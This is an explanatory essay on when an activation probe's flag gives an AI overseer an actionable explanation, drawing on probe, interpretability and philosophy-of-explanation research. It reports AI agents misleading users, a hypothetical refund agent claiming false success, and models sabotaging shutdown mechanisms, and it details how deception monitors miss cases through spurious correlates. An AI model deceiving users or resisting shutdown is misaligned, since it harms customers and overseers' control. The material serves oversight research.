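# When a probe's classification counts as an explanation an overseer can act on

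## Probes, failure labels and the overseer's choice

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts a property of what the network is doing, such as whether the answer it is writing is wrong. Researchers have long used probes to study what information a network holds. More recently, they have used them as monitors that run alongside a language model and issue an alert when the probe's score passes a threshold.

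A probe's flag gives the overseer a label, such as "deceptive" or "probably wrong", but not the cause of the failure. Sometimes the label is enough to act on, and sometimes the right response depends on why the failure happened. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how probes work, what else the overseer could learn about a failure, and what the overseer can do about it.

### Training and scoring a probe

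A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its activation vector, which later layers take as input. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, each vector holds 8,192 numbers. The model computes these vectors whenever it produces text, so a monitor that reuses them adds almost no computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report that this takes six orders of magnitude less computation than monitoring with a medium-sized language model.

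Their probe looks for "high-stakes" conversations, where the text suggests that significant harm could follow. To get labelled examples, they had GPT-4o write about 8,000 messages, some high-stakes and some not, and threw out the ambiguous ones. They then ran the messages through Llama and fitted a classifier to the activations at layer 31.

The simplest such classifier is linear. Write h for the activation vector, w for a vector of weights of the same length, and b for a single number. The score is

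p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ maps the total to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the labelled examples, where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. A text has many tokens, so the designer must also turn many vectors into one score. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways to do this. The methods that used every token did best, and a probe on the last token alone did consistently badly.

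This procedure doesn't check whether the model uses the direction w. The weights only have to separate the examples, and anything that tends to accompany the label will help them do it. In the same study, the probe scored a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the probe scored it as low-stakes.

The last component is a threshold, and the monitor flags every case with p at or above it. Training does not set the threshold, so somebody has to choose it.

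### What AUROC leaves open

Most papers on probes report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, but a monitor with its threshold at 0.5 would then flag nothing.

An overseer uses the probe at one threshold. The rates that matter there are the true positive rate (the share of real failures that the probe flags) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags). AUROC averages the true positive rate over every possible false positive rate, including rates of 60 or 80 percent that nobody would accept.

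Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentDecept* how much a probe's detection rate can depend on its threshold. They had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in email, shopping and payment apps under various kinds of pressure, and used a language model as judge to find reports that misled the user. They then replayed the transcripts through a separate open-weight model and trained linear probes on its activations. The probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 1 percent false positives, it caught 18.9 percent of the runs that contained such a claim. At 2 percent it caught 56.8 percent, and at 5 percent it caught them all. There were only 37 such runs, so the exact rates are rough, but the increase from 7 runs caught to 37 came entirely from moving the threshold. The false positive rates are per conversation turn, and the agents' runs averaged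 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm would probably be higher.

McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike the training set, but at a 1 percent false positive rate, the best probe detected 43 percent of high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor they tested detected 55 percent.

How often failures occur also matters. Half the cases in those test sets were high-stakes, which would be unusual in ordinary use. If 100 in 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, a probe with the same two rates would flag 43 of them and 99 of the others, so about seven in ten flags would be false.

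Calibration is separate from ranking. If a probe is calibrated, 80 percent of the cases it scores at 0.8 are positive. An overseer needs probabilities like this, not just a ranking, to weigh the consequences of acting against those of doing nothing. McKenzie and colleagues' probes mostly scored the stakes too low compared with GPT-4o's labels, and their calibration was far off on two of the six test sets.

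A common fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides w·h + b by a constant before applying σ. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, use it on a probe that predicts whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, with a cutoff at 0.5. Temperature scaling makes the scores better calibrated, but it doesn't change their order, the AUROC, or which cases fall on each side of 0.5. Calibration is also an average over a population, so a probe can be calibrated over all answers and still be overconfident about one kind of wrong answer. This matters when testing whether probes can distinguish kinds of failure.

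### One wrong answer, three diagnoses

Suppose a model works through an algebra problem in forty steps and gets the wrong answer. It chose a sound method but dropped a minus sign at step 25, and every later step relied on that error. An overseer could receive three different kinds of information about the failure.

The first is a **failure label**. A correctness probe gives a crude one, "probably wrong", and Subhnil and colleagues define finer ones. They cut a wrong solution off at various steps, let the model continue several times from each cut, and estimate the probability of success from the share of continuations that end in the right answer. V*(t) is the highest probability of success from step t or any later step of that solution. If V*(0) is at most 0.1, the failure is a *capability gap*, meaning the model was unlikely to succeed from any point, even starting from the bare problem.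 If V* stays above 0.1 to the end, it is a *near miss*, and another attempt may well work. If V* starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below partway through, it is a *single-step failure*, meaning one step made the solution unrecoverable. Their example of this type is a sign error, so the algebra failure would be a single-step failure at step 25.

Subhnil and colleagues write that the appropriate intervention depends on the cause of the failure, but they categorize failures by the prospects of recovery. The label "single-step failure" identifies where the solution went wrong, but not why the model dropped the sign. For an overseer deciding whether to run the model again, the prospects of recovery may be more useful to know than the cause. Estimating them by running up to 16 continuations for each cut takes a lot of compute, so it is attractive to have a probe predict the label from activations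 the model has already computed.

An **attribution** is a score for how much each part contributed to the output. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for written reasoning. The method deletes one step at a time, runs the model over what remains, and measures how much less probable each later step becomes. A linear model fitted to these changes has one coefficient for every pair of steps, which gives the importance of the earlier step for the later one. For the algebra problem, the overseer might learn that the final answer depends heavily on steps 3, 25 and 31 and hardly at all on the others.

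That would shorten the reading considerably, but the scores measure dependence, and a correct step can matter as much as a mistaken one. If step 3 sets up the right equation, deleting it could make the wrong answer less probable too. The slip also might not score highly. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured importance by resampling the reasoning. They found that sentences which lay out a plan or deal with uncertainty had more influence on average than sentences which carry out a computation, where a dropped sign would normally occur. Wei and colleagues checked their own scores by deleting the top-ranked steps and measuring how far the probability of the later text fell. Across four models and five datasets, two of them mathematical, their method almost always beat the alternatives. This is good evidence that the scores reflect the model's behaviour, but it doesn't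 show whether a person could use them to find an error.

A **mechanistic account** describes the internal steps that produced the output and supports that description with interventions on those steps. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) gives one for a much smaller problem. Llama 3.1 8B was asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the result by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105 instead of 147.

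To inspect the model's computation, the researchers had replaced parts of each layer with a transcoder. This is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can often describe them. A classifier trained on the pattern of influence between features flagged the faulty step. The researchers traced the signal to feature 91814 in the last layer, which they associated with multiplication. It was unusually active. They reran the model up to that point and forced the feature to zero. The model then added 7 to 14, multiplied by 7, and reached 147.

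Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary probes can detect an error without explaining why the computation went wrong. Their example goes further than a probe's score, because they identify a factor and show that removing it removes the error. They describe this example as a proof of concept and report one other, in which they fixed an error by strengthening a feature. The method takes too much computation for routine checking. They also deliberately avoided models that search and backtrack over long solutions, because that behaviour makes the individual computations harder to see. An equivalent account of the algebra failure would have to identify what inside the model caused it to lose the minus sign at step 25 and show that changing it brings the sign back. The method was demonstrated on a few lines of arithmetic, so it may not be able to do this.

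### The corrections and the people who can make them

Some corrections deal with one output:

- Reject: discard the answer. The overseer only needs a reliable sign that it is wrong.
- Retry: run the model again, from the beginning or from a point before the slip. This is sensible for a near miss and mostly wasted on a capability gap.
- Escalate: pass the case to a stronger model or to a person. McKenzie and colleagues tested a version in which a probe scores everything and a larger model looks at the cases where the probe is least certain. They suggest that a first filter could tolerate false positive rates of 20 to 40 percent, because a false alarm there costs only a second look.

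Others change the system, and with it every later output:

- Change the prompt: for example, tell the model to check signs after each line.
- Retrain: adjust the model's weights with examples chosen to remove the failure. Steering, which changes activations while the model runs, is a lighter alternative. Zhao and colleagues' fix was of this type.
- Restrict: withdraw the model from a kind of task, take away a tool, or switch it off.

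Correcting the system requires more evidence than retrying a solution, usually from many failures. One bad solution is weak evidence that a model habitually drops signs, and mistaken retraining can damage behaviour that was fine before, while a mistaken retry only wastes some computing time.

They also call for different people. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between actions that modify what a model produces and decisions about when to trust, override or escalate it, and matches both to the people who can take them. Developers can change training data or edit a model's internals. Engineers who deploy a model debug its failures in one application. A domain expert, such as a radiologist, can override a particular reading and wants to know whether it rests on clinically relevant features. Auditors work from summaries of the whole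 system and can press for compliance. One can add the content reviewer, who goes through a queue of flagged conversations and can typically reject or escalate each one. Feature 91814 might interest a developer a great deal, but a reviewer has no control that affects it.

EU law will make some of these powers compulsory. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The National Law Review reported that an amendment postponed the first date from August 2026.

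Interpreting an output correctly could mean having a label, an attribution or a mechanistic account. We need evidence of which of these diagnoses improves which correction. A diagnosis improves a correction only if it leads the overseer to a choice that turns out better than the one they would have made without it. In the algebra case, an overseer who can only reject the answer will do the same thing whatever the diagnosis, but one choosing between a retry and an escalation could gain a lot from the right label. A developer deciding what to retrain on might need to know what caused the missing minus sign, or might do just as well by collecting a few hundred sign errors and training on those.

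## The difference between naming a failure and explaining it

Suppose a developer asks why a model keeps dropping minus signs and is told that it tends to make sign errors. The answer is true, but it only repeats the question. A stock example in philosophy comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which doctors ask a medical candidate why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to induce sleep, and they applaud and admit him to the profession.

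Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects the objections to the candidate's answer. If the dormitive virtue is just opium's reliable tendency to make people sleepy, the answer is circular. If it is something further inside the opium, the answer is mysterious because nobody has described it. Either way, the answer leaves out the causal detail that opium contains morphine and related substances that bind to receptors in the brain.

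A probe's label can fail in the same way. A customer-service agent built on a language model might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when it never sent one, and a probe might flag the message as deceptive. If "deceptive" means only that the message misleads, then "it misled the customer because it was deceptive" is circular. If the word refers to something inside the model, such as an aim to mislead, the overseer needs evidence that it exists. The probe's accuracy doesn't make its label an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species perfectly without explaining anything about it.

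The candidate's answer does have a defence. "Opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue" is a poor explanation, but Taylor also considers the claim that Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah because Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue. This is informative because it attributes the difference to the opium and not to Laura or her surroundings. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, add that the medieval scholars Molière was mocking took such words to refer to real powers inside things, so a name could stand for a body of beliefs that explained the effect. (Their experiments also show that people find explanations more satisfying when they contain a name, so an overseer's satisfaction is weak evidence that a label explains anything.) In the refund case, the label "deceptive", if true, would usefully direct attention to the model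 and away from, say, a payment system that had sent the model a false confirmation.

### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward (1997) offers a way to tell when naming a failure also explains it. On his view, an explanation has to let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out the theory of causation behind this view, called interventionism. C is a cause of E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that affects E only by way of C, and random assignment in an experiment is the standard example. A drop in air pressure explains both a falling barometer and the storm that follows. The barometer's fall predicts the storm but doesn't explain it, because holding the needle still would not prevent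 the storm.

The refund agent's overseer would have several questions of this kind. Would the agent have told the truth if its instructions had allowed it to leave a request unresolved? What if the payment tool had returned a clearer error, or if the developers had not rewarded the model in training for closing tickets? The overseer can't answer any of these from a flag alone. The explanation "The prompt told it to close every ticket" would let the overseer answer the first, provided somebody has changed the prompt, rerun the agent and found that false messages became rarer.

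Another tradition starts from the observation that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses the example of paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both had syphilis, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it no longer explains the difference between them. Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation must cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the comparison case. He admits that the rule needs refining, for instance where there is no second actual case to compare.

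The false refund message can be compared with several alternatives, and each comparison needs its own explanation. The agent may have misled this customer and not the previous one because only this payment failed. It may have claimed success rather than admitting failure because of its instructions. If last month's version of the model behaved properly under the same instructions, the difference probably lies in training. The label "deceptive" concerns another comparison, between a model that contradicted the correct information it had and one that never had it. An overseer can use this distinction, because better access to payment records won't help a model that had already read them. But the label justifies ruling out that fix only if the probe can tell lies from honest mistakes.

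### Three conditions for a causal label

An overseer who chooses a correction on the strength of a label makes a chain of inferences: the flag shows that the failure belongs to a category, membership of the category shows that some factor is present, and removing that factor would help. The chain holds only if:

1. A cause, and not a symptom, defines the category.
2. The probe tracks that cause, and not something that usually accompanies it.
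3. Changing the cause changes the failure.

In symbols, let F be the failure, and let C be 1 when the suspected cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The last condition is then

P(F | do(C = 1)) > P(F | do(C = 0)),

where "do" means that somebody sets the value of C instead of merely observing it. Training a probe normally involves only observed examples, so even an AUROC of 1 leaves this inequality open.

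#### Whether a cause defines the category

Some medical diagnoses identify the cause of a patient's symptoms, but others may not. Every heart attack involves the death of heart muscle that has lost its blood supply, so a doctor who diagnoses one has identified the cause of the patient's chest pain. Major depression is a syndrome, a cluster of symptoms that tend to occur together. Maung (2016), in *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry*, explores the possibility that cases of depression have no single cause in common. He cites estimates that up to half of them do not involve the stress-hormone disturbance proposed as the cause in one prominent hypothesis. If the cases have no common cause, the diagnosis would mean that the patient has one of several underlying states, without indicating which.

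"Deception" looks like a syndrome in this sense. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms, lists four processes that can produce the same behaviour. A model may be following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a habit such as "finish the task" that training rewarded, or pursuing a goal of its own. Any of these could have produced the false refund message. Probes themselves also provide some evidence of variety. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is a ceiling, because the study matched probes to types with hindsight. Different types of deception also need not have different causes.

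A syndrome label can still rule out some causes. Doctors are supposed to diagnose depression only after excluding thyroid disease, brain tumours and other conditions, so the diagnosis implies that thyroid hormone won't help. A label can also narrow down the remaining causes. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that "arthritis or lupus" is not an explanation of joint pain but two candidate explanations, one of them wrong. In *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry*, Maung replies that both are autoimmune diseases. A doctor who knows only this can consider drugs that act on the immune system and order antibody tests to decide between the two. A deception flag would be useful in the same way if it reliably excluded ignorance. Maung concedes that exclusion alone is a low standard, since "not tuberculosis" would then count as an explanation of a cough.

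#### Whether the probe tracks it

The word "emergency" probably misled McKenzie and colleagues' probe because it so often accompanies high stakes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for similar correlations affecting lie and deception probes from earlier work. They asked three open-weight models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once playing someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated true from false answers with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. However, every false answer followed a role-play prompt and no true answer did, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the prompt. When both kinds of answer followed the same role-play prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438, both worse than chance,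 while two others hardly changed.

Another test put truth in conflict with following instructions. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The wrong answer, "[11]", follows the formatting instruction, and the right one, "(13)", breaks it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate wrong answers that followed instructions as more truthful, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39, and the exception did badly on most of the other tests. The probes probably made this mistake because the true answers in their training data usually followed instructions too.

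Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly, which separates truth from obedience. It reached 0.976 with the shared role-play prompt and a perfect score on the obedience test. They note that the perfect score is unsurprising given how they chose the data. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes did almost perfectly on all three tests for known companions but still scored 0.171 with the shared prompt, so there are probably other companions that nobody has identified.

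The probe tracks falsehood, meaning a conflict with what the model says as its ordinary assistant self. A probe could detect falsehood perfectly without showing whether role-play, a bad instruction or a habit from training caused it.

Gupta and colleagues also tested deception probes on role-play, but scored the results the opposite way. They used false statements that were not attempts to mislead, including sarcasm, an actor's recital of a deceptive line and a medieval peasant's view of the world. Two published probes often flagged these statements, and Gupta and colleagues count the flags as false alarms. Von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag the medieval physician, because false content can harm a user whatever the model's reason for producing it. Either choice can be sensible, depending on how the probe is used. A reviewer deciding whether to show an answer to a patient would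 want the physician's errors flagged, but a developer collecting examples of a tendency to mislead would not want role-play or sarcasm in the dataset.

#### Whether changing the cause changes the failure

Gupta and colleagues recount a case in which a plausible label may not have explained the behaviour. Schlatter and colleagues had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow it, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to complete the task. If they are right, clearer instructions should reduce the sabotage, and a developer who tried to train away a survival drive would be working on the wrong problem.

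Gupta and colleagues cite research on refusals as a success. In that work, researchers found a direction in the activations of several open-weight models that seemed to control whether the model refuses a request. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, but their scores on general capability tests stayed close to normal. The capability check is essential because a model too damaged to write a sentence would also have stopped refusing.

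Intervening on a model's internals can also show that a name is misleading. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines sparse autoencoder features and their automatically generated descriptions. One feature was described as "references to coffee", but both its activation and its steering effects centred on the token "coff". Another, supposedly about pigeons and airborne topics, was active in suitable contexts, but steering with it had unexpected or incoherent effects.

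A failed intervention is hard to interpret because, as Gupta and colleagues note, the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best direction for controlling it. If steering along a probe's weights has no effect, the probe may still be a good detector, and the cause of the behaviour may be elsewhere, such as in the prompt.

Even a label that meets all three conditions can be the wrong explanation for a particular case. In a companion article, *The causal explanatory functions of medical diagnoses* (2016), Maung describes a patient who has had a stroke on the left side of the brain, which often paralyses the right side of the body. This patient's right side was already paralysed by cerebral palsy, so the stroke diagnosis is correct but doesn't explain the paralysis. An overseer can check a single output by rerunning the same case several times with and without the suspected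 cause.

### Acting without the cause

Much of medicine works without knowledge of mechanisms. A randomized trial can show that a drug brings about recovery without showing how. An overseer could run the same sort of trial on a label by randomly assigning several hundred flagged outputs to a retry or an escalation and adopting whichever turns out better. The trial would establish that the correction causes a better outcome, but it would not identify what caused the failure. Defenders of this approach hold that the overseer doesn't need to know that.

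An overseer can have good reason to act on a failure without knowing its cause. Blocking the false refund message protects the customer equally well whether the model was confused or scheming, and finding the cause doesn't guarantee a better remedy. Gupta and colleagues want stronger causal evidence in general, but they accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring and further investigation. They also take seriously the objection that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent.

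A trial finds only the remedy that works best on average for everything under the label. Among patients with the same diagnosis of depression, one with a sudden, severe melancholic depression may need a tricyclic antidepressant and electroconvulsive therapy, while psychotherapy may better suit one with a history of trauma. Suppose that seven in ten of the false refund messages come from an ambiguous prompt, and the rest from training that rewarded claims of success. Rewriting the prompt would easily do best in the trial, but three in ten of the failures would continue. If the company then moved the agent to a product whose prompt was already clear, the probe would still flag false messages correctly, but rewriting the prompt would prevent almost none of them.

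Interventionists call this a limit on a relationship's invariance, the range of changes over which it holds. Under Hooke's law, the force a spring exerts is proportional to how far it is stretched, but this stops being true if it is stretched too far. The pairing of a label with a remedy also has a range, and a trial inside that range doesn't show where it ends. Someone who knew that the prompt caused most of the failures could have predicted that the remedy would stop working in the new product.

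A defender of trials could reply that the overseer should split the label by which remedy works and repeat the trial whenever conditions change. This seems right for retries and escalations, since their results come back quickly.

Trials are much less practical for retraining, for failures too rare to supply enough cases, and for failures too harmful to allow on purpose. In those situations the overseer has to predict what a correction will do in untested conditions. Gupta and colleagues ask for causal evidence for safety arguments of this kind, which must hold when conditions change. Causal findings also have a limited range. Zhao and colleagues' multiplication feature explained one error in one calculation, and forcing it to zero elsewhere might do harm.

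### Causes at different levels

An overseer who does need a cause will usually find several. Gupta and colleagues allow that the cause of a behaviour may be a training signal, a condition in the prompt, the scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) or a mechanism inside the model. The instruction to close every ticket, the activity of certain features in a late layer and the rewards given in training could all have caused the same false refund message, if changing any one of them would have prevented it.

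A more detailed explanation is not always a better one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) considers the most detailed account possible, a record of every computation the network performed on an input. This record is causal and accurate, but far too long to help anyone understand the network's behaviour. In Maung's medical example, the immediate cause of any cough is a set of nerve signals to the breathing muscles, but a doctor wants to know about the infection or tumour behind them, partly because treatment can target it. Similarly, any single carcinogen in tobacco smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, whereas smoking accounts for most of them and is what public health campaigns try to change.

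Woodward has described cases, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a coarse description makes the fine detail irrelevant, or nearly so. For example, anyone who knows the temperature and volume of a gas can predict its pressure without tracking the molecules. These cases offer a reply to some critics of interventionism, who argue that it must always favor the most detailed explanation because that one answers the most questions about what would have happened otherwise. An engineer can use the same idea to check whether a model's internal features matter. If rewording an instruction stops the false refund messages regardless of which features are active, the engineer can ignore the features, but if the rewording works only when certain features are inactive, the internal detail matters. Researchers who do look inside must then choose what level to study, since, as *Causality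 is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, a "feature" may be a single neuron, a direction in activation space or a component of a circuit.

The choice depends on who is asking and what they can change. In an example Lipton borrows, a farmer blames a famine in India on drought, while a World Health Organization official blames it on the government's failure to store food. Both are right, but only the official's answer identifies something a government could do differently. In the refund case, the engineer who writes the prompt needs to know whether its wording made the difference. A developer who can retrain the model needs to know which rewards or examples encouraged false claims of success. The developer might also use an account of the internal mechanism to check that retraining had removed the tendency and not just hidden it from the probe.

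## When a diagnosis is worth having

Decision theory can measure how much a diagnosis improves a correction. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) treat an explanation as a signal that someone sees before making a choice, and value it by how much it improves the outcome on average. The same method works for a label, an attribution or a mechanistic account.

### The value of a signal

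In this framework, a decision has four ingredients:

- The states, s, are the possibilities the decision-maker is unsure about. Each has a prior probability.
- The actions, a, are the available choices.
- The utility, u(a, s), is the score for taking action a when the true state is s.
- The signal, V, is what the decision-maker sees before choosing. How informative it is depends on p(v, s), the joint probability of each signal and state.

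Suppose an overseer must handle mathematics answers that a checker has marked wrong. The states are Subhnil and colleagues' three types of failure, and the overseer can either escalate or retry. The numbers below are invented, on a scale where 1 is a correct answer with no extra effort.

| | Capability gap | Near miss | Single-step failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures | 50% | 20% | 30% |
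| Escalate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Retry | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Without a label, the overseer should escalate everything, for a score of 0.60. Retrying everything would average only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.39. With a perfect label, the overseer can escalate the capability gaps and retry the rest, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.39 = 0.69. The label is therefore worth 0.09 per failure.

The general formula for the score with a signal is

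R_V = E_v[ max_a E_s[ u(a, s) | V = v ] ],

where E is an average weighted by probability. For each possible signal, work out the expected utility of every action, keep the highest, and then average over the signals. Guo and colleagues call R_V the rational agent benchmark, because nobody who sees only V can do better on average. The score without a signal is R_∅ = max_a E_s[ u(a, s) ], and the value of information is R_V − R_∅.

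### Potential value and actual value

The benchmark assumes a decision-maker who knows p(v, s) exactly and always picks the best action. People don't meet these assumptions, so Guo and colleagues define three values.

The theoretic value of explanation is R_X − R_∅, where X is all the information about the case, such as the problem and the model's full solution. In the example, this value would be 0.09 if a perfect reader could tell the type of failure from the solution. It is zero for a reviewer who can only reject wrong answers. The value is a property of the task, so it is the same for every explanation method. Hullman concludes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers shouldn't test explanations on tasks where this value is small.

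The human-complementary value subtracts what people can already do without the explanation. It is R_X − R_{A^H}, where A^H denotes their unaided decisions and R_{A^H} is the ideal agent's score when it sees those decisions instead of X. Suppose the overseers already recognize near misses by reading the solutions, but mistake single-step failures for capability gaps and escalate them. They score 0.66, which leaves 0.03 for a diagnosis to add.

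The behavioral value of an explanation is how much it actually raises people's scores. Researchers estimate it by giving the explanation to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves' average scores. If seeing the label led these overseers to retry half of the single-step failures, they would score 0.675, for a behavioral value of 0.015. The behavioral value can be negative when an explanation misleads people.

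Guo and colleagues illustrate the first two values with hospital data, in a task where a doctor decides whether a patient with possible heart disease needs an invasive biopsy. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any signal. They tried four kinds of explanation for a model's prediction, two of them attributions and two of them similar past cases. On their own, all four held much less than this, and they added little to the doctors' own decisions, which the researchers had inferred from written X-ray reports. Most of the possible gain was in the patient data itself, so an explanation would have had to help the doctor read that data better. (The same paper applies the measures to earlier experiments with people and to an audit using sparse autoencoder features.)

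### Why an ideal reasoner has no use for a probe

If Z is an explanation computed from the input X and the model's output Ŷ, then Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 is

R_{X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z} = R_{X ∪ Ŷ}.

An ideal reasoner who has the input x and the output ŷ gains nothing from the explanation Z. Together, x and ŷ determine Z whatever the true state is, so seeing Z can't change the probability of any state, and the best action stays the same.

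This argument applies to probes because a model's weights and the text it has processed determine its activations, which determine the probe's score. Guo and colleagues explicitly include summaries of activations and internal features in their definition of an explanation. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) discusses an earlier version of the argument, in which a language model's representations of a sentence hold exactly the same information about any task as the sentence itself. In the algebra case, an ideal reasoner with the forty written steps would already know whatever a probe could detect at step 25.

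The result depends on two conditions that often fail in oversight. The first is that the reasoner sees everything the model saw. If a reviewer can read a chatbot's reply but not its hidden instructions, a probe may reveal something the reviewer could not work out from the reply. The second is that a given text yields the same explanation in every state. This condition can fail when an overseer wants to know whether last week's retraining made the model more inclined to mislead. The same conversation could produce different activations depending on whether the retraining had that effect, so a probe could be informative even to an ideal reasoner.

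Even when both conditions hold, people can't extract everything a text implies. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pseudorandom number generator. A short program and a starting number determine all of its output, but a good generator's output looks random to anyone with limited computing power who doesn't know the starting number. For such observers, processing can make information usable that wasn't usable before. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a measure of information that processing can increase in this way.

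More information can also do harm. Pimentel and Cotterell found that, with very few training examples, a probe given detailed representations from the language model BERT predicted less accurately than if it had ignored the input and relied on overall frequencies. The probe had fitted itself too closely to those examples. An overseer who has seen only a handful of mechanistic accounts might similarly read too much into them.

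Guo and colleagues describe several ways people fall short of the ideal. Some perceive the evidence imprecisely, and an explanation can help them if it is easier to use than the evidence. Others have the right beliefs but choose badly, and an explanation may help them judge when to trust the model's answer. Someone with no idea how the model's outputs relate to the truth can't assess an explanation and needs a direct statement about the state, such as the probability that the answer is correct. A calibrated probe can supply this probability, but a list of active features can't unless the overseer already knows what those features usually occur with.

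Real people can be far from the ideal reasoner in Proposition 1. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, asked people whether a person or an AI had written a social media post. With the post alone, they were right 50.2 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Adding an ordinary language model's list of features to look for raised this only to 51.2 percent. The researchers then fitted a simulator to about 21,000 human decisions and used it to train the model to write lists that would lead people to the right answer, which raised accuracy to 63.8 percent. The model wrote both kinds of list from the post alone, so neither would have helped an ideal reasoner.

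Part of the improvement may have come from lists that hinted at the answer. After the training, 81 percent of the lists for AI-written posts pointed to features that suggest AI authorship, compared with under 40 percent for every other method. Participants may have picked up on this implied verdict rather than learned to read the posts better, although a verdict was enough for the decision they had to make.

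### Distinctions that change the action

In the mathematics example, a cruder label that only separates "recoverable" from "not recoverable" also scores 0.69. The overseer retries near misses and single-step failures alike, so telling them apart has no benefit.

This changes if the overseer can also roll back, deleting the solution from the faulty step onward and letting the model continue from there. Suppose a rollback is worth 0 for a capability gap, 0.5 for a near miss, which may have no clear faulty step, and 0.95 for a single-step failure. The three-way label now gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.765. The two-way label still gives 0.69, because across all recoverable failures a retry averages 0.78 and a rollback 0.77. The extra category now adds 0.075 per failure, where before it added nothing, although the probe is no better. Without a label, the overseer would still escalate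 everything, because rolling back every failure would average 0.385.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove the general rule. However much a signal improves predictions, it has value only if at least one of its possible readings would make another action better than the one the decision-maker would have taken without it. They mainly study whether a human expert's opinion adds anything to a model's, but they note that the result also applies to an additional diagnostic test.

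The researchers tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using five radiologists' opinions on five conditions to update a model's predictions. When a correct detection and a correct all-clear counted equally, the opinions that improved the predictions most also tended to be the most useful for the decision. The researchers then made a correct all-clear worth five times as much as a correct detection, so it was best to report a condition only if its probability exceeded five in six. Under this scoring, the opinions had no estimated value in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. They were as informative as before, but they almost never moved a probability across the new threshold.

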